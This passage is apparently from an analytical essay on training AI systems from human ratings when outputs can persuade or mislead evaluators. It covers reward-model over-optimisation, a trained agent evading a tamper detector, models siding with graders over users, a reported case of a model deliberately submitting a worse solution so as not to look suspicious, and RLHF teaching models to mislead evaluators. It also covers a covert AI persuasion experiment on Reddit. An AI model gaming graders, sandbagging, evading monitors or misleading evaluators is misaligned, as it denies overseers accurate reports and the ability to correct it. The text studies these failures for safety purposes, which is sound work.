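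However, the correction can hide large errors on a minority of outputs. If 5% of the outputs are condolence notes, the predictor could overrate those by 2 points and everything else by about 0.5, and the overall gap would still be 0.6. A random sample of 400 would include only about 20 condolence notes. A developer who cares about these notes should brief evaluators on more of them than a random sample would include, then weight the results so that the notes count for 5% of the total.

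### Choosing the draft with the highest prediction

The average is enough for comparing two versions of a system, but training searches for outputs that the predictor scores highly.

The simplest form of this is best-of-*N* selection, in which the system writes *N* drafts and delivers the one with the highest predicted score. Suppose briefed evaluators would give each of 100 drafts a 5, and the predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.8. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the predictor overrates the winning draft by about 2 points, giving it about 7, the top of the scale.

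Subtracting the 0.6 found by the audit doesn't help here, because taking the same amount off every draft leaves the same draft on top.

If the drafts are equally good, the user loses nothing by getting the overrated one, though the developer is misled about how good it is. When the drafts differ in quality, selection also yields some better ones, but the score rises much faster than the quality. The last two columns below assume that true quality varies with a standard deviation of 0.4.

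| Drafts | Overrating, drafts equally good | Real gain, quality varies | Overrating, quality varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

Going from 10 drafts to 1,000 raises the predicted rating by about 1.5 points and the informed rating by about 0.3.

These figures are too pessimistic in one way, because they include errors that don't affect which draft wins. Some of the 0.8 comes from evaluators, who wouldn't give exactly the same rating twice, and some of the predictor's error is probably shared by all the drafts written for one request. But the figures are also too optimistic, which seems worse, because they treat the errors as random noise, unrelated to how good the draft is. If a predictor's training data has no briefed cases with a certain trick, it will tend to score drafts that use the trick by their immediate appeal,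 so it will overrate manipulative drafts the most.

Suppose one draft in 1,000 uses such a trick, and the predictor always scores it above its rivals. An audit of 400 ordinary drafts has a 67% chance of containing no example. If the system delivers the highest-scoring draft from each batch of 100, about 9.5% of batches will contain the trick, and so will the same share of delivered outputs. An audit of 400 delivered outputs would then contain about 38 examples. The auditing in step 5 therefore has to cover what the system delivers after selection, and has to start again whenever the selection gets stronger.

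### Over-optimisation

Researchers call the general problem over-optimisation. A reward model is a proxy for what people want, and early work found that past some point, optimising a system harder against the proxy stops improving its true performance or makes it worse. Researchers usually measure the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which expresses how far the system's choice of outputs has moved from the original model's. For best-of-*N* selection, the divergence is at most ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, or about 3.6 for 100 drafts and 5.9 for 1,000.

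The proxy's accuracy also depends on how many human comparisons it was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a scaling law that takes this into account. To test it, they used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of what is truly good and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its feedback. The law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, both for best-of-*N* selection and for a method that shifts the system's probabilities towards higher-scoring outputs.

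That is a very good fit, and it suggests that a developer could forecast how hard to optimize before collecting more data. Applying it to informed ratings takes some care, because the gold standard was another model scoring the same text. The gap between proxy and gold came from limited data and a smaller model, not from missing facts about how the text was produced. For the pipeline above, the briefed ratings are the data that count, because ten thousand immediate ratings would teach the predictor a lot about taste but nothing about how people react to learning that a child was invented.

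An experiment by Uesato and colleagues shows more clearly that a detector can pass its tests and still fail once an agent is trained against it. In a simulated world of apples and movable blocks, they trained a network to recognise tampering from labelled examples. It detected every episode of tampering by an agent that was not in its training data. They then trained a new agent, penalising it whenever the detector indicated tampering and ending the episode if the estimated probability of tampering went above 50%. The new agent tampered in 84% of episodes, slightly more than agents trained without a detector. It had learned to turn between the two blocks and nudge each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

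The detector was accurate on the kind of tampering that existed when it was built, but training produced another kind. Uesato and colleagues suggest instead using a detector only to decide whether to release a system. A developer could likewise keep a few hundred briefed ratings out of training and use them only for release decisions. This check works less well each time the developer rejects a system and tries again, because repeated attempts also select for systems that pass it.

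### Writing for the grader

So far the system has found outputs that the predictor overrates, but only by chance. A capable model might also infer that it is being graded and deliberately try to get a high grade.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and tests for it by changing what models believe. Reward-seeking is otherwise hard to detect, because a model aiming to please its grader behaves the same as one aiming to help its user as long as the grader rewards what the user wants.

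The researchers made two copies of the same model and trained one on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and style guides, describing a world in which the automated grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and users prefer double ones. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then received ordinary programming tasks. If they mostly use whichever marks the grader prefers in their training documents, the model follows the grader's preferences over users'. The documents had to describe both preferences because, in earlier trials with only one, models tended to attribute the same preference to everyone else.

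The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European law, although the rise was small or uncertain on some tests. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against leadership, which makes it unlikely that later versions were just better at absorbing the documents.

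They also set honesty against getting the job done. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and then can't finish its task without it. These are the shares that broke the promise:

| | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% |
| Late version | 87% | 9% |

The late version's good behaviour depended much more than the other version's on its estimate of the grader's preferences, though the right-hand column alone makes the late version look more honest.

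All of this concerns programming, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They note that a model might follow habits learned from satisfying users in ordinary chat and still reason about graders in programming tasks. But the pipeline described here would also grade every joke and condolence note. A reward-seeking model would write whatever the predictor scores highly. That is fine where the predictor is right, but the model would also have an incentive to look for the predictor's errors, which makes it even less safe to assume that those errors are random.

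Random audits help with this, but at a rate of 4% they don't help much through the reward itself. Suppose a trick gains 2 points when the predictor scores it and loses 3 when briefed people do. With 400 audits per 10,000 outputs, the average gain is

0.96 × 2 − 0.04 × 3 = 1.8,

so the trick still pays. It would stop paying only if people judged more than 40% of outputs. Saunders's larger penalties could make up the difference, at the price of punishing honest outputs more heavily when the evaluators are wrong. At realistic rates, audits have to work mainly by retraining the predictor, so that the trick scores badly even when nobody checks.

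Developers should also choose the audited outputs at random and after the system has written them. If they check only outputs with suspiciously high scores, a system can learn to stay below the threshold. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. The model had obtained the correct answers without permission, and submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

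### What decoupled approval can fix

In decoupled approval, described earlier, the supervisor rates an action other than the one the agent carried out, so an action can't earn reward by changing the supervisor's general mood or standards. If the evaluators in step 2 use the assistant every day, its messages may gradually make them fonder of its style or more generous with everything it writes. A developer can avoid rewarding messages for this effect by having the evaluators rate drafts that the assistant never sent.

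Uesato and colleagues point out that when nobody takes an action, the supervisor rating it has to imagine what would have followed. This is a bigger problem for an instruction to a robot than for a joke, because an evaluator who reads an unsent joke has experienced most of what there is to judge.

Drafts that raise their own ratings remain a problem, as they did for the original proof. Uesato and colleagues, who call such actions self-aggrandizing, think some guarantee might still hold if the agent is sufficiently unlikely to choose one at any step. For manipulative text, selection works against that condition, since a trick used in 0.1% of drafts ends up in nearly 10% of the drafts delivered. Even if the model is unlikely to use such tricks when training starts, training makes it more likely to.

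Decoupling the delivered draft from the rated one also doesn't correct the predictor's mistakes. The delivered draft can sway a person's mood, but it doesn't affect a fixed predictor, which scores a flattering note the same way with or without decoupling. Decoupling helps only with the human ratings that the predictor learns from.

### Simulated evaluators

A developer might try to replace most of the human briefings with a language model's predictions. The model can read a description of a person, the output and the briefing material, and predict the rating that person would give. It can do this for millions of outputs and, unlike a person who has learned how a trick works, can start afresh each time.

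The closest evidence that a model can learn to predict the informed verdict comes from Liang and colleagues, whose simulated customers gave verdicts that matched those of most people. But the model had to predict a reaction that hardly varies, since nearly everyone who wanted an 8K television and didn't get one will be annoyed. Widows' reactions to learning that software wrote the nurse's condolence note would vary much more.

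Other results give some reason for doubt. Chen and colleagues found a weakness in some model judges, and a simulated donor that shared it would mark letters down just because their briefings were long. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, debate helped people but not every model, so new information may change a model's mind in a different direction from a person's.

A developer could test a simulator against labelling experiments with people. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the AI label lowered ratings of accuracy least and ratings of connection to the responder most. Given the same replies, a useful simulator should reproduce that order as well as the fall in ratings. The developer would have to use unpublished experiments, though, because the model's training data may include descriptions of the published ones.

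A simulator is worth having if it predicts which outputs people turn against, not just the average rating. In the example at the start of this section, informed ratings were 0.6 below the predictions on average, so a simulator that subtracted 0.6 from every prediction would get the average exactly right. But it would leave the standard deviation of the errors at 0.8 and would be useless for choosing between outputs. If a simulator cut the standard deviation to 0.4, overrating in the best-of-100 case would fall from 2 points to 1, and a developer could get the same standard error of 0.04 from 100 briefings instead of 400.

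When the simulator and the writer are versions of the same model, the writer's tricks may also work on the simulator, as they may on a critic built from that model, and lead it to wrongly predict that the person would be pleased. Using a simulator from another developer may reduce this problem, but models trained on much the same text probably share some tendencies.

### Asking the model to apply the test itself

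The other substitute for briefing people is to write the standard as a principle and train the model to follow it. Anthropic's constitution does this for reliance, which is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation.

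*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a passage from the spec that criticises models that optimise for immediate approval. The passage asks the model to consider "how the user might respond to relevant information", to consequences they have overlooked, or to a chance to think more carefully. This is close to the informed rating, but it covers any relevant information, not just facts about how the output was made.

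The passage then sets a limit, because a model that privately decides what someone really wants replaces their judgement with its own. If a user might later regret sending an angry email, the model can tell them so and help them think it over, but it should not treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made". In Christiano's design, by contrast, Arthur takes the action with the highest predicted approval, even if Hugh is away.

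For the email, following this limit takes one extra question. With experiential outputs, asking can ruin the result. A model can't ask whether someone would mind a particular twist in a story without giving the twist away, so it has to pick a story using its own prediction. This seems compatible with the passage as long as the prediction only settles how the model carries out a request. Choosing the kinder of two jokes is a normal part of writing a birthday speech. But if the user asks for a savage joke and the model writes a gentle one because it predicts the user would thank it later, it has overruled the user's decision.

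A principle could also be based on whether the model would be willing to tell the person how it is trying to influence them. This is easier to check because it doesn't require predicting anyone's reaction. For example, a model could tell donors that it opened with a family's story because stories hold people's attention, and most wouldn't object, but it could hardly tell them that it had made the family up. However, the test covers only the influences that the model can identify, so a model can sincerely pass it while using a trick that it doesn't recognise as one.

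*SpecEval* (2025) reports significant gaps between developers' specifications and their models' behaviour. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* adds that outsiders often can't tell whether any evaluation covers a behaviour described in a specification, and that tests may become harder to run as models get better at recognising their situation. Mowshowitz thinks many examples in the revised Model Spec don't teach the model what to do in hard cases, because several considerations already settle the answers.

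Højmark and colleagues' results make compliance harder to interpret. The late version of o3 that broke its promise 9% of the time would do well on an honesty test, but it behaved that way because it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A model trained to follow a principle about informed endorsement might base its outputs on what informed people would think, or on what the grader for that principle tends to accept.

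That grader is often another model. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using one to judge whether responses comply with the Model Spec. The researchers found that the grader judged more accurately with a short note for each prompt saying what compliance would mean there, although in theory it needs only the Spec. One note says that an ideal response outputs a single haiku and nothing else.

Anyone can check whether a response is a single haiku by reading it, but reading a consoling message doesn't show whether its recipient would still be glad of it after learning how the system wrote it. The note for that prompt would therefore have to come from people who had been briefed. A developer could test the model's predictions on the 400 audited outputs. Before each briefing, the model that wrote the output would predict the evaluator's informed rating, and the developer would compare that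 prediction with the actual rating. If the model predicts 6 for its flattering messages and briefed evaluators give them 3, telling it to write only what people would endorse on reflection won't stop the flattery.

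## Can an evaluator who has been persuaded judge the persuasion?

The audits described so far treat a briefed evaluator's rating as the right answer. But the evaluator reads the output before the briefing. A persuasive output may already have changed what they believe or want, and they use those changed beliefs or wants to decide whether they approve of it. Their informed rating can then be as ambiguous as their immediate one.

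The problem is worst for arguments, because an argument is meant to change the beliefs its readers then use to judge it. Puns, by contrast, rarely change the standards people use to judge puns.

### Three studies shown and three left out

Suppose a school governor thinks a new reading programme is as likely to work as not. An AI system writes an argument for the programme that cites three favourable studies, each of which should double the odds. The governor's odds rise from 1:1 to 8:1, or about 89%. The system also had three unfavourable studies of the same quality, each of which should halve the odds, but left them out. When the briefing reveals them, the governor should return to 1:1, or 50%.

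If she gives each omitted study only half its proper weight on the log-odds scale, each one divides the odds by √2 instead of 2. The odds then fall to 8 / (√2)³ = 2.83, which leaves her belief at 74%.

If she approves of an argument when it moved her closer to the truth as she now sees it, her approval depends on where she ends up. At 50%, she concludes that she was right to begin with and that the argument pushed her 39 points too high. At 74%, she thinks she started 24 points too low and the argument left her 15 points too high, so it helped somewhat.

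| Weight given to each omitted study | Belief after the briefing | Does she approve? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | No |
| 0.75 | 63% | No |
| 0.5 | 74% | Yes |
| 0.25 | 83% | Yes |
| 0 | 89% | Yes |

Her verdict changes at a weight of about 0.6. At 0.5 she knows everything the system left out and answers honestly, yet she gives a misleading argument a good rating.

The governor could reach 89% without being irrational. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that even an ideal Bayesian reasoner becomes overconfident if a chatbot picks examples that agree with them and they take those examples as representative. The governor's mistake comes later, when she reads the briefing. She may look harder for flaws in studies that contradict what she now believes, or she may have read in the argument that critics of the programme rely on weak research.

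As with Christman's test, more reflection won't necessarily help, because the evaluator reflects with beliefs that the argument has already changed. This may be part of why Claude users who had adopted false beliefs kept approving of the conversations that led to those beliefs.

### How much does a correction undo?

The half weight is an assumption, and research on corrections is mixed on how realistic it is. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that, on average, a very small effect of misinformation remained after correction (*r* = −0.05). Researchers still disagree about whether corrections work for science misinformation. Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend their meta-analysis against critics who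 think they do.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested an unusually thorough correction in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed argue for or against it. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. People rated the arguments for the theory as stronger (4.11 out of 5, versus 3.84), so training on immediate ratings would have favoured the misleading system.

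The researchers then told the misled participants what had happened and gave them a second AI conversation that rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending almost 6 points below where it had started.

So a correction can remove all the belief that an output added. But this correction addressed invented evidence, not omitted evidence, and it was a tailored conversation, which is probably much more effective than a paragraph in a briefing. The overshoot made beliefs more accurate here because most of the theories were false. A briefing this persuasive could also turn evaluators against a sound argument, and their informed ratings would then measure the effect of the briefing rather than the quality of the argument.

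Choices may be harder to undo than beliefs. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". When they told the chatbot to promote those books, 61.2% of its users picked one, compared with 22.4% of search engine users. Participants then chose between keeping the book and taking a $1 bonus. After learning which books were sponsored and what the experiment was for, they chose again.

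In the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points. Only about a third had kept it at first, so this was a net loss of roughly one in seven of them. Those who still kept it may have been right to, since the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, or they may still have been influenced by the sales pitch. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because nobody had read the books yet.

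### Labels and aims

A briefing also has to contain facts that matter to people. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Some people read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label.

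The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Support rose about 1 point less with the AI label than with the human one, a difference that could easily be chance, and messages with the AI label were no less persuasive than unlabeled ones. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was. Most people believed the labels, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. An AI label does lower ratings of comforting messages, but comfort depends partly on who offers it. The persuasive messages relied on evidence, which Gallegos and colleagues suggest people find credible whatever its source.

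Telling people what a chatbot is trying to achieve seems to weaken its persuasion more than telling them it is an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy and had instructions to hide its goal. It moved attitudes by 12.6 points when people saw no disclosure and by 13.1 when they saw an AI label. Nearly everyone had already realised they were talking to an AI. When people also read the chatbot's instructions, the shift was only 6.3 points, and they found the campaign's methods less acceptable.

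This is good evidence for disclosing the aim, but these people read the instructions before the conversation. Evaluators giving an informed rating would read them after the chatbot had made its case.

An evaluator who has been persuaded may also like the persuasion's aim, and people tend to judge a method by whether they like its aim. In *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017) asked 462 US adults about five "nudges", which steer behaviour without restricting choice, such as telling people how others behave in the same situation. They illustrated each nudge with either a liberal aim, such as getting more poor people to use food assistance, or a conservative one, such as getting more high earners to claim tax breaks. They then asked participants to put the example aside and rate the technique in general.

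Participants' politics affected their ratings. Very liberal participants rated techniques about 0.62 standard deviations higher when the example was liberal, and very conservative participants rated them about 0.26 higher when it was conservative. In a second study, 355 people read about the same pension law, and their ratings of its method depended on whether they thought the Bush or the Obama administration had enforced it. A group of 107 senior state and local officials showed the same bias. When the researchers left out the examples and the politicians' names, the difference between liberals and conservatives disappeared.

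The school governor is worse placed than these participants because the argument has just given her reasons to like its aim. Now that she leans towards the reading programme, she may see the omission of three studies as sensible editing.

### Training on persuaded evaluators

Training a model on evaluators' approval can make them more likely to accept wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on tasks with known answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, which evaluators had three minutes to judge. Training with a reward model built for this task raised approval by 6 percentage points but barely changed accuracy. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%.

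In a programming task, where evaluators had ten minutes and could run their own tests, the share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points. Without being instructed to mislead, the models learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests people usually try.

Rushed evaluators and small models may have exaggerated the effect, but later work found a similar effect with AI judges. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained a model to satisfy three judges at once. The training raised the share of wrong answers accepted by all three from 41% to 73% but did not improve accuracy. A judge not used in training also accepted more wrong answers.

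Training on informed ratings would also reward persuasion that still works after the evaluator has been briefed. In the governor's case, she approves of an argument if it leads her to give the omitted studies a weight of 0.5, but not if she gives them 0.75. Training would therefore favour arguments that teach evaluators to discount what they are about to learn. A sentence such as "studies that find no effect usually ran the programme badly" might be enough to lower the weight she gives those studies.

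### The r/changemyview experiment

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and award a "delta" to a reply that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies there without saying so. According to their write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the system wrote 16 drafts for each post and a language model picked the best in a knockout tournament. For some posts, the system also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from their posting history.

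| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI, using the poster's inferred traits | 18% |
| AI, using only the post | 17% |
| AI, fine-tuned on past replies that earned deltas | 9% |
| Human baseline | 3% |

A delta is an immediate rating, and the forum's members learned how the replies were made only when the moderators announced it in April 2025. The accounts had posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the replies in *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) and found that 43% claimed some personal identity and 65% appealed to personal experience.

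The moderators complained to the university, and Reddit's top lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Many people disapproved once they knew the method, but most of these critics had not awarded a delta to one of the replies, so their reactions aren't informed ratings. The researchers wrote up their results before the announcement, so the deltas they counted can't show who would have withdrawn one after learning of the experiment.

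Even if someone had asked those posters, their answers would have been hard to interpret. Suppose one reply argued that paying physics teachers more than English teachers breeds resentment. That argument is equally good whether a person or a machine wrote it. But if another reply described what a trauma counsellor had seen in her work, a poster who learns that the counsellor is invented loses that evidence and should move back towards their old view. If they keep the new view and still approve of the reply, they may have found other reasons for the new view, or they may have forgotten how much they relied on the counsellor.

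### Which version of the person should judge?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a mathematical account of the problem. Standard models of decision-making use one fixed reward function to score actions. Theirs has a family of functions *R*_θ, where θ is the person's current state of mind, including their beliefs, preferences and emotions. An action *a* can change the state of the world *s* and the state of mind together:

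(*s*, θ) → (*s*′, θ′).

The same person can therefore score the same action differently at different times. Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best as judged from every state of mind the person could reach.

In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and gives the first one he sees a score of −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he gives each later one +100. A system that adds up the scores Bob gives at the time loses 100 on the first message and gains 100 on each one after that, so over three or more messages it does best by converting him. Scoring every message by Bob's final preferences is worse, because converting him then raises the total even if there is only one message. Scoring every message by his original preferences would rule out converting him.

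Earlier preferences don't always give the better answer, though. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but isn't pursuing it. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate the life once he had it. By his earlier preferences, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he becomes. Earlier preferences can also prevent improvement. If a man starts therapy approving of his unhealthy habits of thought, a chatbot scored by his views at that time would encourage them.

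A developer could instead judge everything from one idealised state of mind. The informed rating is an attempt at this, but someone has to decide which state is ideal. A governor who read all six studies together and one who read the argument first and the omitted studies later are both "fully informed", yet the first ends at 50% and the second may end at 74%.

Carroll and colleagues see ordinary RLHF as close to scoring by final preferences, since people compare responses after reading them. A briefing gives evaluators more facts, but they still judge after reading. The researchers' own cautious proposal lets a system influence someone only if, in every state of mind they could reach, that person would prefer the result to the system doing nothing. For Bob, only doing nothing qualifies. The rule would also forbid giving someone a sound argument against a belief they would hate to lose. Each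 of the eight objectives the researchers compared either allowed harmful influence or was too cautious to be much use.

### Using evaluators who never saw the output

One way to avoid this circularity is to ask people who haven't read the argument, since it can't have persuaded them. The developer gives them all six studies and asks how likely the reading programme is to work. If they say 50% and people who read the argument say 89%, the 39-point gap counts against the argument.

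Something similar helped the AI judges in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. In a small audit, a judge that had to commit to its own answer before scoring the model's accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, even though it could see the model's answer.

*AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* (Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt) compares how AI conversations and deliberative polls change political opinions. In these polls, randomly chosen citizens read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts. The study covered 2,460 poll participants and more than 4,000 Americans, most of whom discussed the same topics with an AI model. On average, the AI conversations moved people in the same direction as the polls but, unlike polls on US policy, did not reduce polarisation between the parties.

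Kroner Dale and colleagues advise against training models to match the polls. A model could move people in the right direction with bad arguments, and another sample of citizens might have changed their minds differently.

Unexposed evaluators also make mistakes. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), AI judges that saw no argument for an answer tried to check it themselves, and sometimes rejected a correct answer because they had worked out a wrong rule. The order of the evidence also matters, as it did for the donors. People who read the unfavourable studies first might give the favourable ones half weight and end at 26%.

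The larger drawback is that this method works only where the evidence can be separated from the output. Nobody can judge a song or a consoling message without experiencing it. Another drawback is that the immediate and informed ratings no longer come from the same person.

After enough time, a persuaded evaluator might judge almost as if they had never seen the argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a follow-up with 2,782 people, in which the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 within 5 to 10 months of their conversations. But many evaluators would need to reread the argument before rating it, and it might persuade them again. If the argument was sound, the fading also undid a justified change in attitude.

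### Approving methods before exposure

Asking people in advance which methods they would accept, as suggested earlier, also avoids the circularity. Tannenbaum and colleagues' results suggest that the question should leave out the conclusion the argument supports. A developer could ask the governor, without mentioning reading programmes, whether she would accept an argument that cites only the studies that support it.

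Rules about methods can work without anyone judging the result. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. When it argued for conspiracy theories, its effect was 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without the instruction. Arguing against them worked about as well as before. Most people would probably approve of that rule in advance. The remaining 4.6 points may be partly due to selective use of facts, since a system can mislead people with true statements, as the governor's did.

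General descriptions allow this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence, which sounds fine if people don't know that it also had to hide its goal. Too much detail can also be a problem, because reading the full instructions halved the chatbot's effect and might do the same to a good argument. Less specific warnings may do less damage. In *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy belief did not detectably weaken the AI's effect.

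The ethicist Sissela Bok held that people can consent to a type of secret without knowing each one. A reader commenting below Retraction Watch's article applied this idea to r/changemyview, reasoning that the researchers could have asked members whether they would accept deceptive posts for research. The reader expected most to refuse.

However, advance approval can't correct a person's earlier preferences. A novelist might rule out blunt criticism before she has ever received any, but be grateful for it once she does. If developers treat her first answer as final, she won't receive the criticism that could change her mind.

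### Reversing the conclusion

A developer could also ask whether the evaluator would approve of the same method if it supported the opposite conclusion. The governor would read an argument against the reading programme that cites the three unfavourable studies and omits the favourable ones. That argument would take a reader from even odds to 11% confidence in the programme. The governor, now at 74%, would consider it badly misleading. If she approves of the argument for the programme but condemns the one against it, her opinion of the programme is probably the reason.

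The developer could then score an argument by the lower of the two ratings. If she gives 7 to the original and 2 to its mirror image, the original scores 2. If an argument citing all six studies gets 6 and its mirror image gets 5, the argument scores 5 and wins.

Tannenbaum and colleagues recommend a similar remedy for policymakers, which is to show examples of a nudge serving aims from across the political spectrum, because side-by-side comparison makes it easier to discount a bias. Their experiments tested removing the examples but did not test pairing them.

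Reversal can be unfair when the evidence is lopsided. Suppose thirty good studies find a vaccine safe and one poor study doesn't. An article that cites three of the good studies leaves readers with roughly the right belief, but the reversed version, which cites only the poor one, misleads them. An evaluator who condemns only the reversed version is right, but the lower-rating rule would penalize the accurate article. The developer could try the method on an unrelated question where the evidence is balanced, but would still have to define the method. "Cites three studies" is too broad because it covers both the vaccine article and the governor's argument. "Leaves out evidence that would change the conclusion" covers only the governor's.

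The test also passes bad methods if the evaluator accepts them consistently. Someone who thinks any tactic is fair in a debate might accept an invented trauma counsellor on either side.

Some outputs that aren't arguments can be reversed too. A developer could ask the novelist who enjoys flattery whether she would approve of the same praise for a rival's dull manuscript, or ask someone who laughed at a cruel joke to imagine it about themselves. A condolence note has no opposite conclusion, and evaluators who haven't read it can't say whether it consoles. The remaining option is advance approval, which can rule out a forged signature. As with magic tricks, though, it can't rank the notes it allows, so the developer still needs the verdict of the person the note consoled.
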